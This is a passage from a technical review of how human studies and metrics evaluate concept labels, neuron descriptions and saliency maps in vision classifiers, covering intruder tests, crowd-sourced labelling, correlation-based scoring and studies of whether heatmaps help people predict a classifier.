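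Perfect scores in this literature often come from very small tests. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023), eight people, three of them domain experts, answered four intruder questions correctly. Their 32 correct answers cover only four comparisons between concepts, in a network with thousands of possible directions. In *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (2023), 30 participants labelled concepts after seeing three image segments of each. The researchers counted every label as accurate, but a label that fits three segments can still be wrong about the feature.

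Features do not seem to have become easier to understand as classifiers grew larger, at least up to 2023. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann and colleagues ran extensive experiments on single units and found no benefit from a bigger model, more training data, or a different architecture or training scheme. They couldn't include the largest vision model of the time because its developers hadn't released the weights. Their result also leaves open whether learned directions are easier to understand than single units.

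De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, combined the intruder test with two others. Their classifier, LCBM, is a relative of the concept bottleneck model that learns its own concepts, so people have to work out afterwards what each one means. They compared it with BotCL, an earlier model of the same kind. Each of 72 participants answered 18 questions, half about each model, of three types:

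- Find the intruder among five images. Answering "none" counted as wrong.
- Look at four images of a concept and pick another image that belongs with them. The wrong options came from the same model's other concepts.
- Describe a set of images in one or two words, or write "no pattern".

LCBM did better on all three. Participants found the intruder up to 25% more often and the matching image up to 64% more often. To compare descriptions, the researchers used a language model to turn each phrase into a vector and measured how closely the vectors' directions matched, with 1 meaning identical. The similarity between people's descriptions of the same concept was up to 0.35 higher for LCBM than for BotCL.

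The "up to" figure comes from the most favourable comparison, so the typical gain was smaller. Each participant answered 18 questions across two models and three tasks, or about three per model and task, so a few unusually clear or confusing concepts could change the scores considerably.

### Matching a region to a concept

An intruder question tests whether the examples of one concept belong together, but not whether people can tell that concept from the classifier's other concepts for the same class. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) introduced a test for the latter in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, and two recent studies follow it closely.

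A participant sees a photograph with one region highlighted, next to five concepts from the same class, each illustrated by ten example regions. She picks the concept she thinks the highlighted region belongs to. If she is unsure, she can pick up to three, or none. She also marks which concepts she recognises and describes those in one or two words. The researchers convert these words to vectors, as in the LCBM study. They then compute the average similarity between different people's descriptions of the same concept, and the average similarity between descriptions of different concepts in the same class.

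Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, ran this test with 41 people. They compared ACE with MCD, a method that works on a coarse grid and produces blocky regions, and with their own HU-MCD, which adds software that outlines objects and their parts. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, used the same design with 58 people and their own method in place of HU-MCD. In ConEx, a language model proposes phrases for each class, such as "yellow beak", segmentation software finds matching regions in the photographs, and the method builds a concept vector from those regions.

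| Study | Method | Correct match | Concepts recognised | Similarity, same concept | Similarity, different concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | HU-MCD | 70% | 67% | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 2025 | ACE | 43% | 46% | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| 2025 | MCD | 31% | 50% | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| 2026 | ConEx | 72% | 70% | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| 2026 | ACE | 58% | 50% | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| 2026 | MCD | 34% | 62% | 0.47 | 0.39 |

The last two columns provide a baseline that the naming study lacked. Words for the parts of one animal have fairly similar vectors anyway, so a similarity of 0.52 can't be read as 52% agreement, and the gap between the columns is more informative. The gap is 0.24 for ConEx and 0.21 for HU-MCD, but only 0.03 for MCD in the 2025 study, which means people described two different MCD concepts almost as similarly as they described the same one. These figures leave out anyone who didn't recognise the concept,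 so they overstate how well people in general agree.

People can also recognise a concept without being able to tell it apart from others, as happened with MCD. In the 2025 study, participants recognised half of MCD's concepts but matched regions correctly only 31% of the time. Grobrügge and colleagues attribute this to many of its concepts for a class looking alike. When they counted only concepts that a participant had described differently from the other candidates, the share recognised fell from 50% to 38% for MCD, and from 67% to 61% for HU-MCD.

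Absolute scores are not comparable between the two studies. People matched 43% of ACE's regions in one and 58% in the other, although the method was the same. The chance level also depends on how a study scores multiple picks. A single random pick is right 20% of the time, but three random picks include the right concept 60% of the time. Grobrügge and colleagues took 20% as chance and excluded participants who scored below it, which can only raise the averages.

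The significance tests in *ConEx* also look odd. In the 2025 study, ACE scored 12 percentage points higher than MCD on matching, with a p-value of 0.029. In the 2026 study, which had more participants, the gap was 24 points, but the p-value was almost the same, at 0.028. On recognition, the gap between the two methods grew from 5 to 13 points, while the p-value fell only from 0.377 to 0.355. A gap twice as large in a larger sample should normally give a much smaller p-value, unless people's answers also became much more variable. ConEx's lead over the other two methods is large enough to be believable, but somebody should recheck these tests.

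### The same concepts with and without heatmaps

Neither of these studies shows how much the highlighting itself contributes. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *FaCT* by showing people the same concepts in two versions. FaCT is an image classifier with a built-in sparse autoencoder, so its predictions depend only on the autoencoder's features. Its design also lets researchers calculate exactly how much each pixel adds to a feature, which removes one common reason to distrust a heatmap.

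The researchers drew 200 features at random, half from an early layer and half from a late one. For each feature, they made one figure with the ten images that activated it most and another with the same images plus heatmaps. They added figures for 60 ordinary channels from a comparable network without the autoencoder, all with heatmaps. They divided the 460 figures among ten groups of volunteers so that nobody saw both versions of a feature. About four of the 38 volunteers rated each figure for how interpretable and consistent it was, from 1 to 5.

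The volunteers rated FaCT's features far above the ordinary channels in both layers. This is some evidence that learned directions can be easier to understand than single channels, a question the 2023 experiments on scale had left open.

The effect of the heatmaps is harder to judge. Ratings rose by about 0.5 points for early-layer features and by less for late ones. A feature that responds to upward curves gained 2.5 points, which is plausible because "curve" is hard to guess from ten photographs of unrelated objects. But the published comparison covers only features that had averaged 2.5 or less without heatmaps, and with about four ratings per figure, some of those averages were low by chance. If a feature deserves a 3 but averages 2.5 among the first four people, four new people would probably rate it nearer 3 even if they saw the same figure. This effect, regression to the mean, could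 account for part of the gain. But it should also lift the late-layer features, so the larger gain in the early layer suggests that the heatmaps did help there. A comparison across all 200 features would settle the question because it would avoid this selection bias.

Two people can both give a figure 5 points while one has "dog" in mind and the other "white stripe on the face", so the ratings don't measure agreement about what a feature shows, either. There is indirect evidence that the volunteers at least agreed on which features were clear. A separate vision model scored how alike the highlighted regions of each late-layer feature were, and all 38 volunteers' ratings correlated positively with that score, 20 of them strongly.

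### Agreeing on the wrong reading

The level of agreement between annotators limits how often their names for a feature can be right. If half of them call a feature "eye" and the other half call it "wing", and it responds to only one of these, then at most half are right. High agreement removes this limit, but it doesn't show that the name is correct, because annotators could also agree because they look at the same photographs, through the same kind of saliency map, and use the same everyday words.

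The same photographs can support two readings. De Santis and colleagues note that in their sample intruder question, a person could pick the correct image either because it shows the only bird or because it shows the only animal with a black coat. Every participant could get this question right while half of them misunderstood the concept. Elsewhere in the same paper, a concept whose strongest images show trucks also responds to a photograph of a turtle, but people who saw only the strongest images would all have written "truck".

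Heatmaps can rule out some of these mistakes. The instructions for the FaCT study include a set of images that seem to share the colour black, but the heatmaps cover only part of each black area. However, a misleading heatmap misleads every annotator in the same way. If a saliency method tends to highlight eyes regardless of what the classifier uses, annotators will all write "eye" even when the classifier is using something else.

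Some methods also build human agreement into the concepts. Grobrügge and colleagues credit the clarity of HU-MCD's concepts to segmentation software trained on outlines that people drew. ConEx goes further by using software to select regions that fit ordinary English phrases, so people are likely to describe these regions in similar words. Both papers find that masking the regions worsens the classifier's predictions, which shows that the predictions depend on them. But masking a yellow beak removes its colour, shape and texture together, and the classifier may have been using only one of these.

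In the intruder question with the black bird, it would help to show the classifier a white bird and a black dog and see which of them activates the concept. Adding participants would not solve this problem.

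## Does a label describe the feature or only its strongest examples?

Researchers usually check a label on the same images that suggested it, namely those on which the feature is most active. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, did this for Describe-and-Dissect, their automatic method for labelling neurons. Paid crowd workers saw the ten photographs that activated a neuron most, next to labels from four methods, and rated how well each label fitted, from 1 to 5. The neurons came from a ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Describe-and-Dissect averaged 4.15 and the runner-up, CLIP-Dissect, 3.67. (These averages leave out about a quarter of the responses, in which a worker's choice of the best label contradicted that worker's own ratings.)

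A label can fit the ten strongest photographs perfectly and still be wrong about most of the others.

### A label that passes the test and fails elsewhere

Suppose feature 1 of the invented bird classifier responds to anything red near the top of the frame. Here is how it behaves on 1,000 photographs:

| Photographs | Number | Activation | Red crown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-crowned bird, head near the top of the frame | 10 | 1.0 | yes |
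| Berries, roofs and other red things near the top | 40 | 0.5 | no |
| Red-crowned bird, head lower down | 50 | 0 | yes |
| Everything else | 900 | 0 | no |

An annotator looks at the ten photographs that activate the feature most strongly and labels the feature "red crown", and every rater agrees. But the feature is active on 50 photographs, and only 10 of them show a red crown. It is also inactive on another 50 photographs that show one.

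Two standard measures describe these failures. They treat the label as a prediction of when the feature is active:

recall = active images that show the concept / all active images = 10/50 = 20%

precision = active images that show the concept / all images that show the concept = 10/60 ≈ 17%

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) point out in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that asking raters about only the images that activate a feature most strongly measures only recall, and counts only those images as active. By that count, "red crown" has a recall of 10/10. Precision isn't measured, because raters don't see images on which the feature is inactive.

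Recall alone favours labels that are too broad, and precision alone favours labels that are too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron that responds to pets. The label "animal" has perfect recall, but it includes bears and flamingos, which don't activate the neuron. The label "dog" has perfect precision because every dog activates the neuron, but it misses cats.

### Correlation over the whole dataset

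One measure that catches both mistakes is the correlation between activation and concept presence over all N images in a dataset:

ρ = (1/N) · Σ (aᵢ − mean of a)(cᵢ − mean of c) / (σₐ · σ_c)

Here aᵢ is the feature's activation on image i, cᵢ is 1 if the image shows the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and σₐ and σ_c are the standard deviations of the two. The correlation is high when the feature is strongly active on images with the concept and weak on images without it. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 photographs are outdoor scenes, including all 50 on which the feature is active. Three possible labels then score as follows:

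| Label | Fits the ten strongest | Recall | Precision | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red crown | 100% | 20% | 17% | 0.25 |
| Outdoor scene | 100% | 100% | 6% | 0.11 |
| Red near the top of the frame | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.95 |

All three labels pass the usual test. Even the correct label scores below 1, because the concept is either present or absent while the activation can be 0.5 or 1.0.

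Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 measures by damaging correct labels. They deleted half of the marks that show where a concept appears, to imitate a label that is too narrow. Separately, they added false marks until the total doubled, to imitate one that is too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both tests. Recall never fell when they added false marks, and precision fell for only 46% of neurons when they deleted real ones. Correlation fell for more than 99% of neurons in both.

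Four other measures passed, including the overlap score that network dissection uses, although that method can still accept poor labels because its threshold is lenient. Correlation was also the best at separating right labels from wrong ones on neurons with a known function, such as final-layer neurons that each represent one class.

The measure loses this advantage when researchers take a common shortcut and compute it on a sample of half strongest images and half random ones. With 25 of each, adding false marks lowered the score for only 60% of neurons. The high proportion of strong examples brings the measure close to recall again.

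Researchers still judge neurons by the images that activate them most strongly. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses a vision-language model to test whether a single visual feature explains a neuron's top 20 images, although it also validates this procedure with a prediction task on held-out images. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) adds a step that checks whether the proposed concept activates the neuron. This check would show that "red crown" in the example above is a poor label, because most red-crowned birds don't activate the feature. It would miss the problem with "dog" as a label for the pet neuron, because dogs do activate that neuron.

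### What a 13% error rate does to a rare concept

To compute the correlation, someone has to judge whether each image shows the concept. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, found an affordable way to do this with crowd workers. Each worker saw a label and 15 photographs and selected those that contained the concept, at a cost of 0.4 cents per photograph. With three workers per photograph, testing one label on one neuron would cost about $600 for the whole probe dataset, ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 photographs.

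The workers also make mistakes. To estimate how often, the researchers took five neurons with clear concepts, such as "lizard", had nine workers judge each of 300 photographs, and compared the answers with ImageNet's labels. The workers disagreed with the labels 13% of the time. Some of those answers may still be correct, because ImageNet gives each photograph a single label and a photograph can contain more than one thing.

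An error rate of 13% sounds tolerable, but most concepts are rare. Each ImageNet class accounts for 1 in 1,000 validation photographs. If one worker judges 1,000 photographs and errs equally often in both directions, the expected result is:

- false positives: 999 × 0.13 ≈ 130
- true positives: 1 × 0.87 = 0.87

Fewer than 1 in 100 of the photographs the worker selects would show the concept. Suppose a feature is active on exactly the photographs that show the concept, always at the same strength, so that its true correlation with the concept is 1. The correlation measured from the worker's answers would be about 0.07.

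Adding workers helps less than one might hope. If their errors are independent, a majority vote of three lowers the error rate to 4.6%, which still leaves 46 false positives for every real example. A majority vote of nine leaves about three false positives per real example. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, since a photograph that misleads one worker will often mislead others.

### Choosing the images and pooling the answers

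Judging fewer photographs saves money, but if a concept appears in 1 of every 1,000 images, a random sample of 90 has a 91% chance of containing no example of it. The correlation then can't be computed. Oikarinen and colleagues instead used importance sampling, which draws informative images more often and then corrects for the oversampling.

An image affects the correlation most when its activation and its concept value are both far from average. The computer knows the activation of every image. For the concept it needs a guess, which comes from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. The chance of drawing an image is then roughly proportional to the size of this product:

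(activation − mean)/σ × (SigLIP's guess − mean)/σ

If importance sampling draws an image 20 times as often as uniform sampling would, the answer for that image counts one twentieth as much. The shortcut of mixing strong and random images lacks this correction. Importance sampling reached the same accuracy as uniform sampling with about a thirtieth of the images. A bad guess from SigLIP makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, because every image still has some chance of being selected.

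The researchers also replaced vote counting with Bayes' rule. Suppose k of m workers say that the concept is there, each worker errs with probability η, and the probability before any votes (the prior) is π. Then the probability that the concept is really there is:

P = π(1−η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ / [π(1−η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ + (1−π)ηᵏ(1−η)ᵐ⁻ᵏ]

With η = 0.13 and a prior of 1%, the probability that a concept is present is only 31% even when both workers vote for it. They are about twice as likely to have both made a mistake as to have both correctly spotted a rare concept. With a prior of 50%, the same two votes give a probability of 98%.

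The researchers tried a fixed prior of 1% for every image and, separately, used SigLIP to set a different prior for each image. The SigLIP priors matched the accuracy of the other methods at about a fifth of the cost, while the fixed prior did little better than a majority vote. Most of the saving therefore comes from adding SigLIP's estimates to the workers' answers, and the researchers call this version a hybrid of human and model knowledge.

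Together, the thirtyfold and fivefold savings reduce the cost of the main study 150-fold, from about $108,000 (the estimated cost of simpler methods at the same accuracy) to $720. The $720 covered 1,000 neuron-label pairs, with 90 photographs per pair and two workers per photograph. On the five test neurons, the average error at this budget was about 12% of the true correlation when using the SigLIP priors and 16% when using the fixed prior.

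### How well do the labels score?

The main study tested five labelling methods on 100 random neurons from a late layer of each of two ImageNet classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16). Linear Explanations looks for the concept that best predicts a neuron's activation over its whole range. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a model similar to SigLIP, to match activations to a word list. INVERT chooses among the names of ImageNet classes and broader groups of classes. MAIA is a language-model agent that can generate and edit images to test possible explanations. Describe-and-Dissect captions the images that activate the neuron most strongly, then uses a language model to summarise the captions.

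| Method | ResNet-50, fixed prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT, fixed prior | ViT, SigLIP prior | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| MAIA | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| INVERT | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

A correlation of 0.19 means that the label accounts for about 4% of the variation in activation.

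The winning method, Linear Explanations, had some advantages. Two of the researchers had created it, and the version they tested gets its concepts from SigLIP, which also supplied the priors in two of the columns. With the fixed prior, its lead over the next method shrinks to between 0.02 and 0.03, not much more than the statistical uncertainty of the averages. It still comes first in every column, which makes sense because it is the only one of the five methods designed to explain weak activations as well as strong ones.

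In an earlier study, Describe-and-Dissect easily beat CLIP-Dissect when raters saw only the ten photographs that activated each feature most strongly. In this study it fell well behind on the vision transformer, and on the ResNet-50 which of the two did better depended on the prior. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that methods based on the strongest images produce labels that are too specific to describe weaker activations. The comparison isn't exact, because the earlier study covered four layers and this one used a different language model inside Describe-and-Dissect. But it suggests that a good rating on the strongest images is little evidence that a label fits the other images.

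Workers' mistakes explain some of the low scores, but probably not most of them. If the error of 12% to 16% on the test neurons applied to the whole study and always lowered the score, the best method's true average would still be only about 0.22 or 0.23. But the test neurons had unusually clear concepts, and workers probably make more mistakes on a label like "colorful festive settings", which Describe-and-Dissect gave to one neuron.

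In an automatic version of the test, which used SigLIP instead of workers to rate every image, Linear Explanations scored 0.24 on the ResNet-50 and 0.30 on the vision transformer. Even these low scores are probably inflated, since SigLIP was in effect used to check its own labels. Longer labels scored higher. A version of Linear Explanations that uses ImageNet's class labels rose from 0.18 with one concept per neuron to 0.29 with an average of 4.4. Many neurons respond to several different things, and a short label can't cover them all.

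Crowd workers also can't judge some specialised labels. The instructions for the label "ground beetle" told workers to look the term up if they didn't know it, but a task of 15 photographs took about 15 seconds and paid 5 cents. A worker who spends one second on each photograph won't tell ground beetles from other beetles, or a redpoll from other small birds with red on the head. If a neuron makes such a distinction, the correct label may score no better than "beetle". Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that their test may favour simple labels for this reason, and they recommend using experts for specialised subjects.

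### Human descriptions as the answer key

Comparing labels with descriptions people have already written would avoid the cost of new crowd work. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) published the largest collection of such descriptions in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*. They took 20,000 units from seven vision models and showed crowd workers the 15 images that activated each unit most, with only the active regions visible. For each unit, three workers described what the images had in common, which produced 60,000 descriptions. They used these to train and test MILAN, a model that writes descriptions for new units.

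For one of the networks, MILAN's descriptions scored 0.38 for similarity to the human descriptions and network dissection's scored 0.24, as measured by BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare two texts. Hernandez and colleagues intended this comparison as a sanity check, not as direct evidence that MILAN is useful or reliable. Later papers used the same human descriptions to rank methods, sometimes by tiny margins. *DeViL* (2023), for example, reports average scores of 0.382 for its own method, 0.381 for an image-captioning method and 0.362 for MILAN.

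Bai and colleagues found a much simpler way to score well, which was to label every neuron "depictions". They tested this on 103 neurons that they considered reliable because at least two of the three human descriptions were similar. Each column below uses a different measure of text similarity:

| Compared with the human descriptions | CLIP | MPNet | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Depictions" for every neuron | 0.786 | 0.250 | 0.854 |
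| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.777 | 0.109 | 0.849 |
| MILAN | 0.770 | 0.139 | 0.847 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.739 | 0.197 | 0.837 |
| The human descriptions with each other | 0.788 | 0.122 | 0.848 |

These BERTScores are evidently on a different scale from those above. The constant label, "depictions", beat every real method on all three measures, although Describe-and-Dissect was slightly ahead on two of them in the last of the four layers. On MPNet and BERTScore, the constant label was closer to the human descriptions than those descriptions were to one another.

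Bai and colleagues attribute the high scores of vague labels to disagreement between annotators. When three people describe a neuron in three different ways, a vague word is moderately close to all of them, while a precise label can match at most one or two. They conclude that the dataset is too noisy to serve as ground truth. But the similarity measures are probably partly responsible too, since a word like "depictions" is related to almost any description of a picture. If a measure favors general relatedness over precision, such a word could outscore a precise label even when the annotators agree perfectly.

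The annotators saw only the images that activated each neuron most strongly, a deeper problem that better agreement wouldn't solve. Hernandez and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to grass near animals but not to grass alone. An annotator who sees 15 patches of grass may well write "grass", and couldn't tell from those patches that the label is wrong. A method that copies the annotators would then get a perfect score for a label that is too broad.

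The descriptions still contain some information about the neurons. Hernandez and colleagues took a classifier that had learned to rely on text in its training images and used MILAN's labels to find neurons that respond to text. Deleting these neurons made the classifier more robust. This test measures the effect of acting on the labels, so it doesn't depend on the human descriptions being right about every neuron.

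### Naming a feature, then predicting it

Oikarinen and colleagues expect labels based on the strongest images to work better for sparse autoencoder features, because each feature is more likely to respond to a single thing. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues tested people on two such features in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (September 2026). They trained sparse autoencoders with 12,288 features on the activations of general-purpose vision models, and chose the two from the features most active on a set of bird photographs.

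Participants saw five of the photographs that activated a feature most strongly. Each photograph was divided into 16 squares, and each square had a score of 0, 1 or 2 printed on it to show how active the feature was there. Participants wrote down what they thought the feature responded to. They then saw ten new photographs, five that strongly activated the feature and five chosen at random, and predicted the score of every square.

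Most people recognised the features as tree branches and water. Their predictions correlated with the true scores at 0.51 on average for branches and 0.63 for water, with large differences between people. These values are much higher than the crowd study's 0.19, but they aren't comparable with it because Chiaburu and colleagues chose two clear features, while the crowd study drew neurons at random. Half of the photographs Chiaburu and colleagues used were also strong examples, which makes correlation behave like recall.

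The feature was inactive in every square of six photographs, and these show most clearly whether a label is too broad. Only 7 of the 16 participants recognised all or nearly all of them as zeros, and those seven had written more detailed descriptions than the others. This suggests that many participants had noticed the right kind of thing but their idea of it was too broad, so they expected activity where there was none.

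The sample is very small. Of 21 participants, the researchers excluded five whose descriptions were missing or very vague, such as "I don't know". This presumably raised the scores, and it removed people for whom naming had failed. The survey covered only two features and took 25 minutes on average. Its main purpose was to validate an automatic version in which a language model does both steps. The model's scores correlated with the participants' at 0.62 over 14 photographs (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87).

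The design also can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of the examples. The person making the predictions had written the label herself and had just seen five photographs with scores, so she could have relied on her memory of them. To measure what the word "branches" adds, the researchers would have to give it to people who hadn't seen the photographs. The participants also predicted a feature's activation, not a classifier's output.

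### Marking features as core or spurious

Annotators can also categorize a feature without naming it exactly. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) asked crowd workers whether a feature shows part of the object that defines a class, a separate object, or the background. A worker who would call a feature "water" and one who would call it "ripples" can both answer "background". The paper calls a feature "core" if it shows part of the object and "spurious" otherwise, so fingers are spurious for the class "band aid".

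Singla and Feizi used late-layer neurons of a ResNet-50 as features. The network was trained to resist small malicious changes to its input, because people tend to find the neurons of such networks easier to interpret. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they took the five neurons with the largest average contribution to the class score. Five workers judged each class-feature pair. Among the photographs that the network had assigned to the class, the workers saw the five that activated the feature most, along with heatmaps and versions of the photographs altered to increase the activation. The altered versions help when a heatmap covers two things. One heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered images showed that the feature responded to the wires.

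Workers judged 160 of the 1,160 pairs spurious by majority vote, and 93 classes had at least one spurious feature. Singla and Feizi then checked whether these labels held beyond the five photographs. For each spurious pair, they took the 65 training photographs of the class that activated the feature most strongly, about 5% of the class. In a new round, workers compared the five strongest of these with the five weakest, and for 152 of the 160 pairs (95%) most workers said the heatmaps focused on the same thing.

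The same kind of study later covered ImageNet's remaining 768 classes. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) reports that 137 workers each completed about 140 tasks at 10 cents per task. According to *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), the 1,000 classes together have 4,370 core pairs and 630 spurious ones. The check on further photographs succeeded for 96% of the core pairs but only 87% of the spurious ones. The spurious labels, which indicate a problem, are therefore less reliable, perhaps because an object's surroundings vary more than the object does.

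This check goes 13 times deeper than the original five photographs, but it stays within the top 5% of one class. It can't show whether a "water" feature also responds to glass in photographs of other classes or ignores most of the water in the dataset. The check tests recall more strictly but doesn't measure precision.

Singla and Feizi also tested whether the marked regions matter to an ordinary ResNet-50, a different network from the one that supplied the features. They added noise to the regions and measured how far accuracy fell. For the class "drake" (a male duck), accuracy fell by at least 41.5 percentage points when they added noise to any of the spurious regions, such as the water, and by at most 4.6 points when they added it to any of the core regions, such as the bird's head.

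In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise on some spurious region did much more damage than noise on some core region. A class needs only one such pair of regions to count, which makes the criterion easy to meet. The "drake" result is stronger, because noise on every spurious region did more damage than noise on any core region. Someone who knows that the classifier relies on water therefore has reason to expect mistakes on drakes photographed on land.

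## Do saliency maps help people predict a classifier?

Saliency maps have helped people predict a classifier's output a great deal on some tasks and not at all on others. Many experiments that ask for such predictions show people the maps without naming the features behind them. Singla and Feizi didn't ask anyone to predict the classifier's mistakes on drakes.

### Early tests of the maps and their readers

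A map can teach people about a classifier only if it depends on the classifier. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing trained networks' weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputing the maps after each step. Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should, and so did raw gradient maps, which show how much the class score changes when each pixel changes slightly. But Guided Backprop, which traces the score back to the pixels and discards negative signals on the way, produced nearly the same map for the randomized networks as for the trained ones.

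In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, although this network had learned nothing general about zeros.

This problem is hard to spot by eye. With Integrated Gradients, another common method, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several rounds of randomisation, even though randomising the top layers had already scrambled which pixels counted for and against the class. An edge detector, a simple filter with no trained network, produces pictures that look much like some saliency maps.

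The findings about particular methods are less certain than the general warning. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the images used. Guided Backprop also passed when the test used specially built images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label.

Passing such a check doesn't show that a person can learn anything from the map. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a classifier would report a cat (or a horse) in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants saw 12 similar examples with the classifier's answers. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps, but only on the examples.

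Participants who saw saliency maps correctly predicted 60.7% of the classifier's answers, compared with 55.1% for those who did not (p = 0.045), or 8.5 photographs out of 14 compared with 7.7. Participants in all groups predicted 79.4% of the correct detections, but only 46.9% of the false alarms and 36.7% of the misses, which is worse than guessing. They expected the classifier to be right 67% of the time, but it was right on only 6 of the 14 photographs (43%).

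The maps did change what people noticed. When participants listed the features they thought the classifier used, 84% of those named by people with maps were things a map can highlight, such as legs or ears, compared with 55% for people without maps. People with maps mentioned the background and colours less often. This may have hurt them where the real cause was poor lighting or contrast, which a heatmap cannot show. When the classifier had missed an animal, the map was nearly blank because there was little evidence for the class to display.

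### Predicting without the map

Colin and colleagues designed a stricter test. Each participant studied five photographs, each shown with the classifier's answer and a saliency map, and then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new photographs without maps. Participants did this three times, for a total of 15 examples and 21 predictions, each with two possible answers. The researchers collected data from 1,150 people on a crowd-work platform but analysed only the 723 who passed a practice session, a quiz about the instructions and attention checks, so the results describe careful participants who had shown they could use a map.

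Participants don't see the maps during the test, because the maps could reveal the classifier's answer. If they were shown, even a useless method that stamped a blue square on every photograph the classifier labels as a wolf would let participants predict perfectly. Participants can still look back at the five examples they just studied, so that the test doesn't depend on memory.

(HIVE, a 2022 test in which people pick the correct prediction out of four shown with explanations, measures whether they can notice errors.)

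One comparison group studied the same photographs and answers without maps. This group is necessary because people learn from examples even without maps. The group scored 75% on one task, and a researcher who had tested only people with maps might have credited the maps with that entire score.

Another comparison group saw uninformative maps, which came from a model of what catches the human eye and took no account of the classifier. Any extra picture might make people pay closer attention, so if these maps had helped as much as real ones, the benefit would have come from the attention. Each participant belonged to only one group, because someone who does the task first without maps and then with them will improve through practice.

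In two of the three tasks, the classifier was wrong on half the photographs, so a participant who ignored the classifier and named the animal would score 50%.

### From accuracy to a utility score

The utility score is the ratio of accuracy with maps to accuracy without. For Grad-CAM on the task of telling huskies from wolves, the published accuracies give:

| Examples studied so far | With Grad-CAM | Without maps | Ratio |
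|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.6% | 55.7% | 1.39 |
| 10 | 85.7% | 66.2% | 1.29 |
| 15 | 84.1% | 62.9% | 1.34 |

Colin and colleagues define the overall score as the area under the curve of these ratios, which here is about the same as their average:

(1.39 + 1.29 + 1.34) / 3 ≈ 1.34

So people with Grad-CAM predicted about 17 of the 21 answers, and people without maps about 13.

A ratio's maximum depends on how well the comparison group does. If people without maps score 75%, perfect prediction gives 1/0.75 ≈ 1.33, so the score of 1.34 would be impossible. All the scores for a task also share one comparison group of about 30 people. If that group happened to do badly, every method would look useful.

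### Huskies, leaves and foxes

Each of the three tasks used a different classifier. The researchers trained the husky classifier on biased photographs so that it relied on the background (snow or grass) instead of the animal. The leaf classifier separated two plant families that people can't tell apart by leaf shape, so they had to notice details such as the veins or the edge. The third classifier was an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The researchers tested it on kit foxes and red foxes because it often confuses them.

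The table shows accuracy averaged over the three rounds, with the published utility score in brackets. An asterisk marks methods that did significantly better than no map.

| Maps during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Uninformative | 59% (0.95) | 77% (1.02) | 56% (0.94) |
| Raw gradient | 66% (1.06) | 85% (1.13)* | 60% (1.00) |
| Gradient × Input | 66% (1.06) | 80% (1.05) | 57% (0.95) |
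| Integrated Gradients | 71% (1.15) | 83% (1.11)* | 59% (0.98) |
| SmoothGrad | 74% (1.20)* | 85% (1.13)* | 56% (0.93) |
| Occlusion | 75% (1.22)* | 83% (1.10) | 55% (0.92) |
| Grad-CAM | 82% (1.34)* | 83% (1.10) | 54% (0.90) |

On the husky task, people made fewer than half as many mistakes with Grad-CAM maps as without maps. This was also the task best suited to a heatmap, because the classifier followed one simple rule about a large area of the picture. Most people would not have guessed the rule, since they expect a dog classifier to rely on the dog.

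Scores improved less on leaves, partly because the baseline was higher, but the best methods still removed about 40% of the mistakes. On the foxes, no method beat having no map.

Colin and colleagues have only thin evidence for their conclusion that a wrong explanation is worse than none. People given the uninformative maps did 3 or 4 percentage points worse than people given no maps on two tasks, and slightly better on the leaves. But the uninformative maps certainly didn't produce the gains that real maps did, so extra attention can't explain those gains.

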